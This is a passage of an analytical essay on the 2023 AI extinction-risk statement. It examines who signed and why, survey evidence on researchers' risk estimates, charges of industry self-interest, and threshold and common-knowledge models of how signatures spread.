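These precautions delayed the listing of some signatures. One participant complained that people who had signed at his request, some of them well known in their fields, were still not listed when the statement was announced. He thought this mattered most to academics, who were unlikely to start working with Hinton or Russell but could have used the list to find colleagues at their own university who shared their concern. The helper replied that new names had appeared since the launch and that the team was working around the clock.

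The center's later list adds many people, including Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, a former prime minister of Nepal, an Apollo astronaut, and Brent Goff, the chief news anchor of DW, a broadcaster that had covered the statement. None of these five was on the list of 31 May, so they cannot have influenced anyone who signed before publication.

### A signatory who did not believe in extinction

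The center could verify signatures, but not how each signatory understood the sentence. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at Harvard's Kennedy School, signed before publication and was surprised by the headlines. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* on 1 June that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought it posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, which people should take seriously without panicking, and he had believed the statement said this.

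He traced the misunderstanding to a talk he had recently given at the RSA Conference, a large computer security conference, where he had grouped AI with synthetic biology and nuclear weapons as technologies whose misuse could be catastrophic. He had argued that humanity was becoming too powerful for its systems of government. When the statement arrived, he put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket". He thought asking for as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He later thought he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and less to the comparison.

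Schneier had not changed his mind between signing the statement and writing about it. He quoted his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, in which he said he was "less worried about AI" and regarded fear of it as a mirror of society. He expected new dangers to appear in weaker machines long before anyone built a very powerful one. Readers of the book could have predicted that he would reject the statement as the newspapers understood it. The organisers either did not know his views or thought the sentence was broad enough for him, and he signed it without noticing the problem.

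He also agreed with a reply to the statement by the philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. They guessed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. If so, they argued, people should give more weight to urgent risks, such as growing inequality and the use of AI by power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies. They were wrong about the first two signatories, Hinton and Bengio, who both thought that superhuman AI might arrive within five years, but they may well have been right about many of the others. The statement gives no date, so a signature on it doesn't show how soon the signatory expected such AI.

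According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the center had wanted a consensus about risk, but Schneier's case suggests that some of the agreement was about the wording. His name still appears on the longer list, which dates from July 2023 or later, possibly because he never asked anyone to remove it. Anyone who counts the signatories as believers in extinction risk is therefore including at least one person who publicly denied it. Schneier ended by telling himself not to sign group statements any more.

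Schneier is a single case, and he spoke up partly because he writes a widely read blog. A signatory with the same doubts and no blog might have said nothing. But "extinction" is the fifth word of a one-sentence statement, and most professors who signed it presumably noticed. The pause letter had hidden disagreements of this kind because a signatory could honestly overlook a passage in its 600 words. Overlooking part of a single sentence is harder, so Schneier's mistake is more surprising and probably less common.

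Sara Hooker, who led the research lab Cohere for AI, and Shelby Austin, the chief executive of Arteria AI, also criticized the statement. They said at a business conference in Toronto that it was harming the quality of public discussion and causing unnecessary anxiety, according to The Logic's *Cohere for AI head urges a more serious discussion on AI risk*. They had a point, because the sentence didn't explain why Hinton was afraid or what he thought anyone should do. Bengio had set out his reasons at length a week before, but far fewer people would have signed a statement that included them.

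### Did the companies sign for their own benefit?

Many people doubted the executives' motives. One charge was that a company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors and customers how powerful the product is. Another was that an established company might welcome strict rules because they keep competitors out. If complying with a law cost every AI developer $10 million a year, a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up could not pay. Amir Hajian, a vice-president at Arteria AI, told Brownell that the success of the message of doom might help the companies that already had a lead.

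A third version is that talk of distant dangers protects companies from rules about present ones. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the American cigarette makers whose executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. The cigarette makers decided to ask for more research rather than fight the evidence against smoking directly. In his view AI companies act very differently, flooding the debate with risks that may arise in future. One weakness of the comparison is that the cigarette makers wanted people to fear their product less. An industry that hopes to avoid regulation takes a considerable risk by inviting governments to think of its product as they think of nuclear weapons.

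Altman's conduct that spring gave the critics some evidence. Two weeks before the statement appeared, he asked the US Senate for regulation. But he also threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's planned AI rules, which he said went too far, and then partly withdrew the threat, as DW reported. This suggests that he wanted to choose his own regulator, though he may also have sincerely feared future systems and thought the European rules would burden ordinary products without making anyone safer. Since the statement proposed no remedy, Altman could sign it and keep recommending the rules he preferred.

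In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger answers the charge by arguing that work on AI safety existed before Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies cannot have invented the fear of extinction as a "corporate scam". He is right about the history. He was defending the idea to Bengio's group in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, and in his long email he pointed his colleagues to a series of interviews about AI risk with researchers including Shane Legg of DeepMind. Legg, who signed the 2023 statement, had therefore been discussing the subject for at least eight years. But a company can make use of an old and sincere idea, so this history does not show that every executive who endorsed the idea was sincere.

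The other common reply was that most of the signatories were academics, who had no AI company to protect. The center's list of 31 May supports this. It has 376 names, and the table sorts the 375 people who gave a post by that post. The figures are approximate because a few posts are hard to classify.

| Post given | AI Scientists | Other Notable Figures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University only | 98 | 156 | 254 |
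| Company only | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| University and company | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Nonprofit, government or other | 7 | 33 | 40 |
| Total | 161 | 214 | 375 |

About two-thirds of the signatories gave only a university post. Even among those whom the center called AI scientists, academics outnumbered company employees by roughly two to one. Of the 75 people who gave only a company, 54 named OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. These 54 made up about one in seven of all signatories, and most were researchers and engineers rather than executives. A plan to gain a commercial advantage cannot explain why a professor of cognitive robotics in Sheffield or a professor of logic in Málaga would sign.

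The count is a limited defence. The organisers chose which names to publish, and this may have raised the share of academics because a professorship is an easily recognised sign of standing. Most of the university signatories also came from fields other than AI, including some twenty professors of philosophy, and their freedom from commercial interest does not show that they understood the technology. Some academics had closer links to industry than their titles suggest. Hinton, for example, is listed as an emeritus professor, although he had worked for Google until that month.

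The fact that most signatories were professors does not rebut criticism about the chief executives. Three of the first five names on the list ran leading AI companies, and the New York Times put "Industry Leaders" in its headline. The executives brought the statement much of its publicity, though they were a small minority of signatories. Funding also connected some of those involved. Open Philanthropy had funded both the center and OpenAI, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, had once sat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky signed the statement, as did Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder.

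An academic proposed the statement and a nonprofit collected the names, which suggests that it was not an industry campaign. Such a campaign would probably also have drawn more of the industry. Meta was one of the largest AI developers in the world and could have afforded any regulation that Google could, but none of its leaders signed. The longer list includes only a couple of its employees, among them a research scientist.

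Schneier, who had signed the statement and regretted it, came to think that the public should pay more attention to who was speaking. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), published a few months after the statement, recommends looking at vocabulary, since one faction describes AI's dangers in terms of safety, another in terms of ethics, and others in terms of security or economics. This method is little help with the extinction statement, because Altman, Hinton and a professor of art in Ohio all endorsed the same words. Their actions are more informative, but signing committed the chief executives to nothing, so they would have signed and gone on training their next models whether they were frightened or calculating.

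## Private concern before 2023 and why public signatures spread quickly

A signature on the extinction statement shows what someone was willing to say publicly in May 2023, but not when they came to believe it. Some signatories may have begun to worry about extinction only after they used ChatGPT, while others may have worried for years and stayed quiet until more famous people spoke. If most of the signatories were newly worried, AI systems explain nearly all of the signatures. If most had been worried for years, something must have made it easier to say so, and the example of respected colleagues is an obvious possible explanation.

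### The same questions before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly surveyed authors at the leading machine learning conferences about what they expect from AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, sent in 2016 to people who had published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML the year before. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts contacted about half of the recent authors at the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey, in October 2023, which added four more venues and offered each participant $50. The second survey closed almost four months before ChatGPT came out, and the third opened four months after the extinction statement, so they came before and after the shift in elite opinion.

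In all three surveys, respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 and 2023, randomly chosen groups also answered a more direct question about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other groups gave the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would have that result.

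The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the three years. Each row after the first in the table covers a single question.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 738 of about 4,271 (17%) | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, mean | – | 14% | 9% |
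| AI advances cause extinction or similar, median (mean) | Not asked | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| Loss of control causes extinction or similar, median (mean) | Not asked | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| Want society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year when machines have an even chance of beating people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The typical conference author put the chance of something like extinction at 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2023. The share of respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more fell from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023. Support for safety research rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, but by only two after ChatGPT's release. Field-building may have contributed to the earlier rise, though AI also improved a great deal in those six years.

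Only the expected date changed sharply after ChatGPT. It had shifted by one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier. This matches what Bengio and Hinton said about themselves.

These figures can't rule out a change of belief among the signatories. Only 149 people answered the direct extinction question in 2022, so if both samples were random, the true change in the mean could be anything from a fall of about three points to a rise of about four. The field is also so large that a few hundred people could have become much more worried without moving the mean much. If one author in a hundred had raised their estimate from 5 per cent to 50, the mean would have risen by less than half a point. Bengio and Hendrycks both took part in the 2023 survey, but their answers could hardly have affected the result.

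Neither of the extinction questions that AI Impacts repeated has a deadline, so someone who used to expect a catastrophe in 2090 and now expected it in 2040 could give the same probability both times. AI Impacts asked about the next hundred years only in 2023. The surveys are therefore good evidence that ordinary researchers didn't come to think extinction much more likely, but they don't show whether researchers came to think it more urgent.

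### How much a 5 per cent answer means

The AI Impacts surveys have drawn a good deal of criticism. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that the framing of the questions encourages alarm. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, complain that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. AI Impacts is also close to the people who organised the 2023 letters. Grace and her co-authors thank Tegmark, Tallinn and Hendrycks for help with the 2023 survey.

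Grace's *FAQ* addresses the suspicion that worried people were more likely to reply. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of those who answered one question reached the end. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5 per cent among people who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little".

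That is a good reply to the charge that activists swamped the survey, but it also casts doubt on the estimates. One of the answers Grace counted as "very little" thought was illustrated with "I can't remember thinking about this." Someone who says that and then puts the chance of human extinction at 5 per cent has probably made the number up. Grace and her colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. So people who answer "5 per cent" may often mean only that extinction is unlikely but possible.

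The AI Impacts survey answers can be an honest report of what respondents thought, even though they are certainly a poor forecast. In a separate 2022 study, superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave a median chance of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI Impacts used the same wording in 2022 and 2023, so if the wording inflated the answers, it presumably did so in both years.

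### Surveys that asked something else

A second survey from before ChatGPT also found considerable private concern. In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced ChatGPT, whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36 per cent agreed. The Center for AI Safety's statement placed AI alongside nuclear war a year later.

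The 327 respondents were only about 5 per cent of active authors in the field. Many had heard of the survey on Twitter, and 58 per cent worked in the United States, so they may not have been representative. Calling something plausible is also a weaker claim than giving it a probability. But some people who disagreed explained that they found the comparison with all-out nuclear war too strong and would have accepted a milder version.

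Other researchers surveyed conference authors in 2019 and got 524 replies from 2,652 people. The median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. AI Impacts points out that these researchers had reworded many questions and definitions, so the figure doesn't belong in the table and isn't good evidence of a dip between 2016 and 2022.

The largest recent survey seems at first to contradict this, because only 3 per cent of answers to its question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned existential risk. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 replies. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6 per cent, ahead of misuse, misinformation and lost jobs, and another 4 per cent of answers mentioned alignment or control. The researchers report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which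 counts everyone who started the survey. The replies they analysed came from about 4 per cent of the people they emailed.

O'Donovan and colleagues see their result as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in the media and policy. It does show that the extinction statement was a poor guide to what most researchers worry about first. But someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had similar priorities. When they rated eleven possible dangers, 86 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of them.

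*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. The survey can't separate these explanations, but if the first is true, field-building could have changed minds just by giving researchers the arguments to read.

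The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the newest figures, from a standing panel in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. These figures aren't comparable with the AI Impacts results, which concern a different event and come from a sample of conference authors. Still, the experts plainly thought that faster progress raises the risk, so it is odd that conference authors brought their forecasts forward by thirteen years in 2023 without changing their estimates of extinction. Many of them may never have connected the two questions.

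### A taboo subject

Although many researchers gave extinction a real chance, few mentioned it in public. Krueger told the Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field the risk was "a taboo topic", and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". He thinks this delayed the public debate by years.

He named nobody who had lost a job or a grant. His own career counts somewhat against the fear of speaking out, because he argued about extinction with his supervisor's whole laboratory and later became a professor at Cambridge and then Montreal. But one career like his doesn't show that the fear was groundless, and a student who saw how his labmates reacted to him might reasonably have decided to say nothing.

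Krueger has given other reasons for the silence, and they aren't all consistent. He also told the committee that when he arrived in Montreal "nobody was really thinking about it". If so, researchers there had no opinion to hide. In his New Scientist article, he blamed several rounds of hype and disappointment, after which most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the subject again, he wrote, researchers dismissed them as ignorant.

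It matters which of these was most common. Frightened researchers could speak up as soon as it seemed safe. Researchers who had never considered the risk needed a reason to, and ChatGPT gave them a strong one. Those who distrusted outsiders needed to hear the argument from someone like Hinton.

Hendrycks, Tegmark and the Center for AI Safety also reported that worried people had kept quiet. As organisers of the 2023 letters, they were well placed to know, but campaigners tend to believe that people who stay silent agree with them.

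The best independent evidence comes from a question in the AI Impacts surveys about how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2022, 59 per cent of respondents answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". A researcher who spoke up that summer could expect more than half of the field to suspect a misunderstanding, even though the typical colleague would have privately put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent. In October 2023, after both letters, the figure was still 55 per cent, so attitudes among ordinary researchers had barely changed, even if those of famous researchers had.

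### Concealed opinions

Krueger's frightened colleagues were engaged in what the economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), calls preference falsification, which is misrepresenting what one wants or believes because of how others might react. His best-known example is the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. Many citizens disliked their governments but pretended to support them, so each saw a country full of apparent supporters. Once some people protested safely, others stopped pretending, and regimes that had looked secure collapsed within weeks. Hardly anyone had predicted this, because even the discontented had not known how many others felt the same way.

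Kuran's account would explain how what AI scientists said publicly could change so fast while their survey answers stayed the same. But it depends partly on researchers having held opinions that they hid, and the evidence for that is mixed. The surveys show that many would give a worrying number on an anonymous form, but some of them had hardly thought about the subject before they opened it.

Researchers must also have misjudged one another. Michael and colleagues tested this by asking language researchers to predict how their colleagues would answer a survey. The predictions were sometimes badly wrong. Respondents expected 47 per cent of the field to agree that scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in language processing, but only 17 per cent did. They were more accurate about artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities).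 Some 58 per cent thought that understanding its development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority, and respondents predicted about the same split. Language researchers in 2022 evidently knew that their field was divided on that question. They may have been less accurate about one another's views on extinction, which is a more embarrassing subject to discuss.

Kuran also warns that when public opinion turns, people who had been content with the old view have a reason to claim that they secretly doubted it all along. A scientist who said in 2024 that he had always been worried may have been telling the truth, but an anonymous answer he gave in June 2022 would be much stronger evidence.

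### Thresholds

Kuran's account explains why people might be ready to speak, but not when they speak or why small differences can decide whether anyone follows. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, explains both. Granovetter supposed that each person has a threshold, which in this case is the share of peers who must already have spoken publicly before that person will. Someone with a threshold of zero speaks without waiting for anyone, and someone with a threshold of 50 per cent waits for half of the group.

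Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is at most r. If the share who have spoken at step t is r(t), then everyone whose threshold is at or below r(t) speaks at the next step:

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when r = F(r), because nobody who is still silent has a low enough threshold to join.

Granovetter's own example was a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot, but it works just as well for scientists deciding whether to sign a statement. One person has a threshold of 0 signatures, another of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person signs unprompted, which meets the second person's threshold. Their two signatures are enough for the third, and the chain continues until all 100 have signed.

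If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would still sign, but nobody would follow, because everyone else needs at least two signatures and would see only one. The average threshold would rise from 49.5 to 49.51, and the number of signatures would fall from 100 to 1. A journalist would report that the whole field was alarmed in the first case and that only one unusual person was alarmed in the second, even though the two groups have almost exactly the same opinions.

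The lack of a statement in 2019 doesn't prove that scientists were far from making one at the time.

### One admired signature and many unknown ones

In Granovetter's basic example, every signature counts equally. Scientists don't treat signatures that way, and Granovetter allowed for the influence of friends by letting some people count for more than others. Suppose each person's signature has a weight, and someone signs once the total weight of existing signatures reaches their threshold.

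The process in the broken example stopped at one signature, but it continues if the others admire the first signatory enough to count that name as ten. Everyone with a threshold of 10 or less then signs, which makes 11 people with a total weight of 20. People with thresholds up to 20 sign next, then those with thresholds up to 30, and all 100 have signed after eleven rounds. The original chain, where everyone counted equally, took a hundred rounds. An admired first signatory can therefore get the process past a gap in thresholds that would have stopped it, and can also make it much faster.

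Nine extra volunteers with thresholds of zero would have the same effect if the scientists counted each of them as a full colleague. If the scientists gave strangers no weight, 30,000 strangers would have no effect. This may partly explain why Tegmark's invitation in May named three famous people rather than the tens of thousands who had signed his letter in March.

Earlier ties could matter here because they affect how much weight a person gives each signature. A researcher who had studied with Bengio, or argued with him at Asilomar, might take his signature more seriously than a stranger would. But fame also gives a signature weight. A professor who had never met Hinton might have given his signature the weight of ten others because of his Turing Award alone. A chief executive might have been influenced more by a rival company than by any academic.

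New AI systems can have the same effect in the model as an admired person. In the broken example with equal weights, if ChatGPT makes everyone slightly more willing to speak, so that every threshold above zero falls by one, the first signature brings in two more people. Those three bring in another two, and all 100 sign after 51 rounds.

| Group of 100 | Signatures at the end | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
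| Thresholds 0 to 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Threshold 1 changed to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Same change, but the first signatory counts as ten | 100 | 11 |
| Same change, but every threshold above zero then falls by one | 100 | 51 |

We would therefore expect signatures to spread quickly under either the ties explanation or the capability explanation. Both can easily be true at once, since a new system might lower thresholds across the field just when an admired scientist is ready to go first. Hinton's threshold probably fell when he left Google.

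### Common knowledge

Unlike Granovetter's scientists, real scientists often can't see how many others have signed. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the economist and political scientist Michael Chwe argues that people who want to act only if others act need common knowledge. Public ceremonies and Super Bowl advertisements create it because everybody watching knows that everybody else is watching.

Two worried professors may each be willing to say that AI might cause extinction, but only if the other will say it too. Even if a mutual friend tells each of them in confidence that the other is worried, they may not speak. Neither knows that the other has been told, so neither can be sure that the other expects their support. If the friend tells them together, that uncertainty disappears, though neither learns anything new about the other's opinion.

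Anonymous surveys are a poor substitute for the dinner because they don't show which colleagues are worried or whether those colleagues would admit it. Grace's first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, so many people could have learned that the median researcher put the risk of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent, but no wave of public statements followed. Michael and colleagues tried to create common knowledge with their survey, writing that researchers already knew general AI was controversial and that now "we can know that we know". But even if everyone knows a survey's results, no particular person is committed to defending them.

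A public list of names creates common knowledge, which the Center for AI Safety gave as an aim of its statement. The Center published more than 350 names at once, so nobody had to go first in public, in Granovetter's terms. Before 30 May there was no public list, so people had to rely on what the organisers told them, and the organisers could promise that nobody would stand alone.

Private meetings can do the same on a smaller scale. Chwe's work on networks suggests that close groups are good at creating common knowledge because their members know what the others have heard. The conferences in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar brought together groups of this kind. The heads of the three leading companies could all see one another at Asilomar, yet they made no joint statement about extinction for six years, so such meetings cannot have been enough.

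The statement didn't make everyone's beliefs common knowledge either. People could see who had signed but had to guess what each signatory meant, as Schneier's regret shows.

### The missing measurements

Nobody measured AI scientists' thresholds before May 2023, so the model can't show that a cascade took place. If GPT-4 had alarmed several hundred people so much that each would have signed alone, all their thresholds would have been zero, the signatures would have arrived just as quickly, and the famous names in the invitation would have made no difference. Almost any final number of signatures fits some set of thresholds, so choosing a set afterwards explains very little. The weights in the example are also invented.

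The model also has to explain why many researchers didn't sign. On 31 May the center's list included 161 people whom it called AI scientists, while AI Impacts had collected the names of about 21,800 people who published at just six venues in 2022. The center displayed only people it considered notable, so more researchers were certainly willing to sign. But between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents to the 2023 survey, depending on the question, put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10 per cent or more, and a far smaller share of the field signed. Many of those who didn't sign presumably received no invitation. Others may have had high thresholds, or may have thought that a one-in-ten guess on a survey was no reason to join a campaign.

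The organisers could easily have tested whether Hinton's and Bengio's names attracted signatures by putting them in the subject line of half the invitations and comparing the replies. But they were trying to collect signatures quickly and had no reason to run an experiment. Their old emails might still show whether people signed more readily after someone they knew had done so, if the emails record who received each invitation, which names it mentioned and how soon the person answered.

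## Which signatories had earlier ties, and which well-connected scientists refused

The organisers' emails are private, but the names of the signatories and of many participants in the Future of Life Institute's 2015–2017 projects are public. If earlier ties made scientists more likely to sign the extinction statement, the two groups should overlap. They do, though it is hard to say how much of the overlap is due to ties and how much to fame.

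### The first fifty AI scientists

The Center for AI Safety labelled 161 people "AI Scientists" on its list of 31 May 2023. The first fifty run from Hinton to Ryota Kanai, who heads the company Araya. The center's later list is longer, but it includes people who signed after newspapers had covered the statement, so it is worse evidence of how the organisers gathered the first names.

At least eleven of these fifty had signed the 2015 open letter, which is the simplest test of an earlier tie. The Future of Life Institute names 86 prominent signatories, out of 11,251, on the letter's page, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) reported at the time that Tegmark had signed as well. The eleven are among those 87 people. On the center's later list of signatories to the 2023 statement, the count is ten because newcomers move Tegmark out of the first fifty. Any of the other 39 could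 be among the thousands of people the institute doesn't name on the letter's page, and several were still students in 2015.

The overlap is concentrated near the top of the 2023 list. Eight of the first 20 AI scientists had signed in 2015, compared with three of the next 30 and five of the remaining 111. This pattern may reflect fame rather than earlier ties. The center put its famous names first, and the institute presumably chose its 86 for their fame as well, so the lists would share names near the top even if signing in 2015 had nothing to do with signing in 2023.

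Signing a mild letter is also a weak tie. A wider rule counts anyone as connected who, before ChatGPT's release, had held one of the institute's safety grants, helped found a safety organisation, worked or published on AI safety with safety researchers, or supervised a safety researcher's doctorate. The table lists each person in the first row that fits.

| Link before ChatGPT | Signatories among the first fifty | Number |
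|---|---|---|
| Signed the 2015 open letter | Bengio, Hassabis, Hinton, Horvitz, Legg, Norvig, Russell, Selman, Steinhardt, Sutskever, Tegmark | 11 |
| Held a 2015 grant or helped to found a safety organisation | Conitzer, Dragan, Krakovna, Wellman | 4 |
| Worked or published on AI safety with safety researchers | Aaronson, Amodei, Bowman, Fisac, Hadfield-Menell, Kaplan, Krueger, Olah, Phuong, Schulman | 10 |
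| Supervised a safety researcher's doctorate | Song | 1 |
| No clear link | The other 24 | 24 |

So at least 26 of the fifty had some earlier tie. The first row comes from public lists, but the others required some judgement about individual cases. For example, Ian Goodfellow wrote a 2018 paper with the safety researcher Paul Christiano about inputs that fool image classifiers. He is in the last row because the paper was mainly about security, but somebody else could reasonably put him in a different row. A full search of everyone's publications would probably find more links.

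About ten of the 26 signatories with earlier ties were safety researchers themselves, including Russell, Tegmark, Krakovna and Krueger. Nobody needed to persuade them, so their signatures aren't evidence of whether ties helped persuade people to sign. If we exclude them, 16 of the remaining 40 signatories had a tie.

Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor listed sixth, has the closest tie of any signatory. She was one of two doctoral advisers to Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. The center's press release calls her the most cited scholar in computer security and privacy. Hendrycks's other adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, also signed the center's statement, as did Bengio, who had supervised Krueger. Organisers can easily write to their old supervisors, so this is the sort of pattern we would expect if earlier ties helped produce the statement.

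The proportion of signatories with earlier ties means little without a comparison to equally eminent scientists who did not sign. If the same proportion of them had similar ties, then ties made no difference.

### How many of the 2015 signatories signed again

One way to find non-signatories is to check who from the 2015 letter later signed the extinction statement. Excluding Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, the institute's page lists 85 people. By 31 May 2023, 24 of them had signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's longer list brings the total to 28, or 33 per cent.

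Some of these people had stronger ties than others. Thirteen worked for or had founded an organisation that studied existential risk, such as Bostrom's institute at Oxford or CSER. CSER named another 14 on 11 January 2015 as among the first to sign, and many of them had just come back from Puerto Rico. The remaining 58 include Hinton, Bengio and LeCun.

| Group on the 2015 page | People | Signed by 31 May 2023 | On the later list | Share on the later list |
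|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff or founders of risk organisations | 13 | 7 | 8 | 62% |
| Others whom CSER named as early signatories | 14 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| Everyone else | 58 | 11 | 14 | 24% |
| Total | 85 | 24 | 28 | 33% |

People with closer ties signed at higher rates, but the middle group, the early signatories, is small. If the 20 signatures in the lower two groups had been distributed at random among those 72 people, the early signatories would have received six or more of them about one time in seven. CSER also named only some of the people who signed early, so a few of the 58 in the lowest group belong in the middle group, probably including Bart Selman and Ilya Sutskever.

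A person missing from the list may have refused to sign, but may also have received no invitation or never got round to answering it. The center also displayed only some of the names it collected, and each copy of its list ends with a button for showing more. The top row shows that five of the 13 people who studied existential risk for a living are missing, including Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*. He obviously didn't stay away because he thought the danger was imaginary. Musk and Steve Wozniak are missing too, although both had signed the pause letter.

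The comparison still needs people who did not sign in 2015, and the whole field is a poor choice. The center's AI scientists amount to less than 1 per cent of the conference authors whom AI Impacts counted, while the rate was 28 per cent among the 72 people on the 2015 page who did not belong to risk organisations. This very large gap is almost useless as evidence, because most conference authors are students or junior researchers whom the center would not have displayed, while the institute had picked its 86 because readers would recognise them.

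A fairer comparison would use scientists of similar standing. The standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning have seven authors in total. Russell, Norvig and Bengio are on the institute's 2015 page, and all three signed in 2023. Of the four who are not on that page, Goodfellow and Andrew Barto signed, while Richard Sutton and Aaron Courville, a colleague of Bengio's in Montreal, did not. The share who signed is higher among those on the page, but seven people are far too few to settle anything.

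Professional standing and a 2015 signature, even together, do not predict well who signed the extinction statement. The institute identifies four of its 2015 signatories as current or past presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of these, Eric Horvitz and Alan Mackworth signed the statement, but Tom Dietterich and Tom Mitchell are not on the list.

Two-thirds of the people on the institute's page do not appear on the center's list, which is perhaps unsurprising because the two texts have so little in common. The guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the signatories of such letters "differed along with the ideas expressed." For many of the people missing from the center's list, the simplest explanation is that they never believed the center's stronger claim.

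### Toronto and Montreal

If ties explain the signatures, they should also cluster by institution, because people who sign will tell their colleagues. As of 31 May, seven of the signatories the center labeled AI scientists listed posts at the University of Toronto, five each at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and four at New York University. Carnegie Mellon has one of the largest schools of computer science in the world, but only one of its professors had the label, and he also worked at Oxford.

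Toronto was Hinton's university, and two of the other six signatories there were Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, the professors he had told students to join if they wanted to work on safety. Russell's centre was at Berkeley, and Tegmark was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Scientists at these universities were the most likely to know someone who took the risk of extinction seriously, which fits the explanation that earlier ties helped produce the statement.

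Montreal does not fit the pattern of earlier ties leading to signatures, because despite Krueger's argument with Bengio's group in 2015, only one AI scientist besides Bengio on the list of 31 May gave Mila as an affiliation. That was Timothy O'Donnell, who also worked at McGill. (Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, signed too, but the center did not count her as a scientist.) Most of the students who read the 66 emails had presumably left by 2023, so the quarrel may have had effects elsewhere. But few of Bengio's colleagues in 2023 are on the list, though they had every chance to hear his case that spring.

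LeCun and Kyunghyun Cho, who was uneasy about the influence of safety funding, were both professors at New York University, and neither signed. Four of their colleagues did, despite any influence LeCun had at the university.

None of this proves that older friendships were responsible. One professor in Toronto could have produced the cluster of names there by forwarding an invitation to all of their nearby colleagues in the last week of May, even if none of them had discussed AI safety before ChatGPT came out.

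### Yann LeCun

LeCun's refusal is the hardest to explain by earlier ties, because his record with the Future of Life Institute matched Bengio's and he had known both Hinton and Bengio for decades.

The technology news site The Decoder noted his absence as soon as the statement came out, along with that of Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. It added that Meta had an open-source policy and had built the LLaMA language models. It would be awkward for a company that wants to share its models widely if its chief scientist compared AI to nuclear weapons, so his job at Meta is one possible reason for his refusal. It was probably not the main one, since he had already rejected Russell's argument in 2019, before LLaMA existed.

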